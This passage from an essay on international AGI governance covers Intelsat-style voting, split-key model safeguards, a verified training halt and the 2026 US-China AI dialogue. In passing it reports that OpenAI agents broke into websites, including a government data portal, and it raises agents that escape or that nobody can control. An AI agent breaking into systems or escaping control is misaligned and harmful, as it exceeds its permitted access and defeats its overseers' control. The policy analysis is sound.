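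A joint project run by governments could give other states more control. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought use the example of the satellite organisation that the United States founded with its allies in 1964. An American company managed the system and held 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more from other members. Western Europe held 30.5 per cent and the remaining members 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could block a decision by voting together. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

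Such rules would give America's allies the say that Amodei's entente leaves out. But they did not attract the main rival, the Soviet Union, which stayed outside and founded its own network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. This caused little concern because a second satellite service threatened no one. If China responded to a Western AGI project by building its own, the Western project's members would probably see that as the danger their project was meant to prevent.

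Including China would require stronger safeguards. The project could encrypt its model and split the key into five parts, any four of which would unlock it. If Washington and Beijing each held two parts and a third member held the fifth, either Washington or Beijing could stop the model from running, but neither could run it alone. This safeguard would fail if somebody copied the model while it was unlocked, and the country hosting the data centre would be best placed to do that.

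Each country's engineers would also go home knowing how to build such a system. This might be the main attraction for Beijing, which would keep that knowledge if the project collapsed. It is also the main objection for people who worry about how many governments can build a dangerous AI.

### A halt that both sides could check

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which the United States and China would lead other countries in stopping large training runs. Governments would gather AI chips in registered data centres, where inspectors could check how they were used.

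Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to check for forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a training history that matched the fingerprints. If a government diverted 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips to a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 would find at least one diverted chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

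Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Suppose the treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a good chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen hidden chips would need about five years to break the limit, but 1,000 would need only a month. Inspectors would therefore need a nearly complete count of the world's chips, which smuggling makes difficult. The American government is investigating whether an AI chip executive smuggled chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The limit would also have to keep falling. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year, then after five years the sixteen chips could train a model in about a week that had once taken them five years.

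A halt still gives a rival more than the other designs do. China could refuse to sign, could inspect American data centres while Americans inspected Chinese ones, and would keep its chips and engineers if the treaty failed. Inspection would reveal less than it would have in Stalin's Soviet Union, because satellites can already find large data centres. Armed forces that share those buildings would still object.

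The leader would still be ahead if the treaty broke down. If the United States were three months from superintelligence and China six when the halt began, a collapse years later would return both to roughly those positions, and each would suspect the other of preparing for that collapse. A long halt would also delay the medicines and growth that the benevolent plans are meant to bring, which would hurt people who are ill now.

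### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have attempted much less. Their AI talks grew out of trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced that Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade team, would run an AI dialogue and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

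During the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match almost word for word. Under both, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Two days later its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

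Neither announcement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. A channel is still needed. OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack.

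Bessent described the agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that they might agree on how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). A government gives up little by sharing its testing methods, because it can do so without revealing its best models.

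Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore running the dialogue with Beijing and tightening chip controls on China in the same month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI must not act on its own in major military actions. VOA's *US,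 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this. Beijing could later say that it had promised nothing so specific. But the promise may be easier to keep than most, because each government has its own reasons for wanting its officers, rather than a machine, to decide whether to start a war.

In the same interview, Bessent insisted that "We must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous, Frudd reports. Trump spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had gone further in October, proposing that the two countries discuss rules and standards for the whole world (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). But he did not indicate which Chinese systems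 such rules would limit. Beijing also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Neither government has publicly offered to give up anything that affects who leads in AI. Washington has not offered to relax its chip controls, limit its training runs or cap its advantage. Beijing has not offered to admit inspectors, restrict its own models or surrender its hold over rare earths. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident America was ahead. If so, the talks might end if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

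The two governments planned their next session for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Either can leave the dialogue without penalty, so it was easy to agree to, but taking part reveals little about what either would do with a decisive lead. The incident channel could reveal more. A government that used it to report that agents from one of its own companies had escaped, before the other side found out, would be admitting something embarrassing to a rival. A government that meant harm would be less likely to do that.
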